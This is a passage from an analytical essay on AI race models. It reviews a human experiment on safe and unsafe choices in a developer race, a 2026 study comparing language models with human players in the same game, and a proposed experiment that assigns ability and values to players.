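Participants who were behind were clearly more reckless only when both players had just made safe choices, and that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When participants had just made an unsafe choice themselves, those who were behind chose slightly more safely.

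Players' positions also depended on their own choices. Everyone had the same ability, so a player could fall behind only by acting unsafely less often than their rival. In race models, followers are behind because they are less capable, and theory predicts that some of them will cut corners to catch up. The experiment provides little evidence about such followers, because its own followers were the players who had been more careful so far. The experimenters describe their findings on position and history as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

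### Does this mean that caution doesn't matter?

Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices in the race. To measure these attitudes, the study had participants pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The result was the same whether or not the analysis accounted for race position and history, and the study was large enough to detect a large effect. If the most cautious participants were unsafe 58% of the time, the estimate's margin of error would allow at most about 63% for the boldest.

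A taste for gambling is different from caution in the sense of the race models, and the experimenters fixed caution for everyone through the payments. In a nine-round race with safe play, a winner got about 109 points, a loser about 9 and a winner with a setback nothing, so every participant had an adjusted enmity of about 0.9 on the scale used earlier. Because the experiment never compared people who had more to lose from a disaster with people who had less, this result doesn't show that the race makes everybody behave alike, whatever their character.

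A greater problem for the models is that participants behaved no differently in the 90% group than in the 60% group, even though the chance of losing everything was 1.5 times as high for any given share of unsafe choices. If people respond so weakly to the probability of a disaster, they may also respond weakly to how bad it would be.

Participants also behaved very differently from what the paper's evolutionary model predicts. With strong imitation, the model predicts almost universal unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%. Its predictions came closer to the data when the experimenters made imitation very weak and random strategy changes more frequent. That much noise pulls the predictions towards an even split between safe and unsafe choices, so the better fit is only weak evidence that people learn by copying success.

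### Can language models stand in for people?

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human participants in the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

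The models also responded to risk in different ways:

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, with almost only unsafe choices at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest.

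GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but mostly in response to different events. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next choice and measured how much the program relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of that reliance for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Similar averages are therefore not enough to show that the model is a good substitute for people.

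Individual people also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among people. All Claude Opus 5 runs fell into two of the patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

Lack of variation among simulated actors is a serious problem for simulating an AI race with language models. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, whether a few aggressive governments set off a chain reaction depends on how many others are nearly willing to arm. A population of copies of one language model would have almost no variation in that willingness, so it might be entirely calm or entirely reckless, depending on which language model the researcher chose. Mixing several language models would add variety, but the mixture might not resemble real developers.

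Simulated results also depend on how the prompt describes the players. Pham and colleagues told some models about their company executive's attitude to risk, using a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play (−0.015). A researcher could therefore get almost any result by changing the description, and would learn more about how well the model follows instructions than about the effect of caution.

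It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. When the story around the game changed but the rules and payoffs stayed the same, its share of unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. Larger models may do better, but they would need similar testing to confirm it.

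In a smaller set of races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led. When the prompt described a bold executive, it made them 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurred because players that are often unsafe move into the lead, not because leading makes them reckless. The human results on race position are confounded in the same way.

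### An experiment that would assign ability and values

To test the earlier conclusions about racers who differ, a new version of the human experiment would have to make disasters harm both players, give one player more ability than the other, and reward the players differently for the same result. In the original, the loser kept their points whatever happened to the winner, so unlike a follower in the basic model, they had no reason to care how safe the winner was.

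A simple version could use the formulas directly. Each player would choose a safety level between 0 and 1, and a coin toss would give one of them a head start of 0.2. A computer would draw the winner using the contest success function with m = 10, and then draw whether a disaster followed. A player would get 100 points for winning safely, and both would get nothing after a disaster. If the rival won safely, a mild player would get 50 points and a hostile player none, which corresponds to adjusted enmities of 0.5 and 1. A separate coin toss for each player would decide whether that player was mild or hostile.

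Half of the pairs would contain one mild and one hostile player. By the earlier calculation, 74% of those races should end in disaster if the hostile player is behind, and 59% if that player has the head start. The experimenters would need about 170 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by counting disasters, whereas the 2026 experiment analysed 172 pairs in total. They would need fewer if they instead calculated the risk of disaster from the safety levels that players chose, because whether a disaster actually happens also depends on chance.

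The same design could test whether caution and enmity combine into one number. Some mild players could start with 50 points, gain 50 for a safe win, keep what they had if the rival won safely, and lose everything in a disaster. They would end up with the same payments as other mild players, so the model predicts identical behaviour. If people mind losing money more than failing to gain it, the players who started with 50 points would play more safely.

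Each part of this design has a precedent. *Risk-Taking Tournaments* (2008) combines a theoretical model with a laboratory contest and finds that a contestant's choice between a safe and a risky strategy depends on the size of their lead. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players who start with unequal amounts of money try to prevent a catastrophe that would threaten the group's remaining money.

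Other researchers have varied resources and ability separately, but in games where players pay into a common fund, not in races. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports that unequal resources hindered cooperation more than unequal productivity did. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, pairs contributed about 70% of their money when they were equal, when only their productivity differed, or when the richer player was also the more productive one. Contributions fell to about 55% when the richer player was the less productive one, a drop that an experiment varying only productivity would not have shown.
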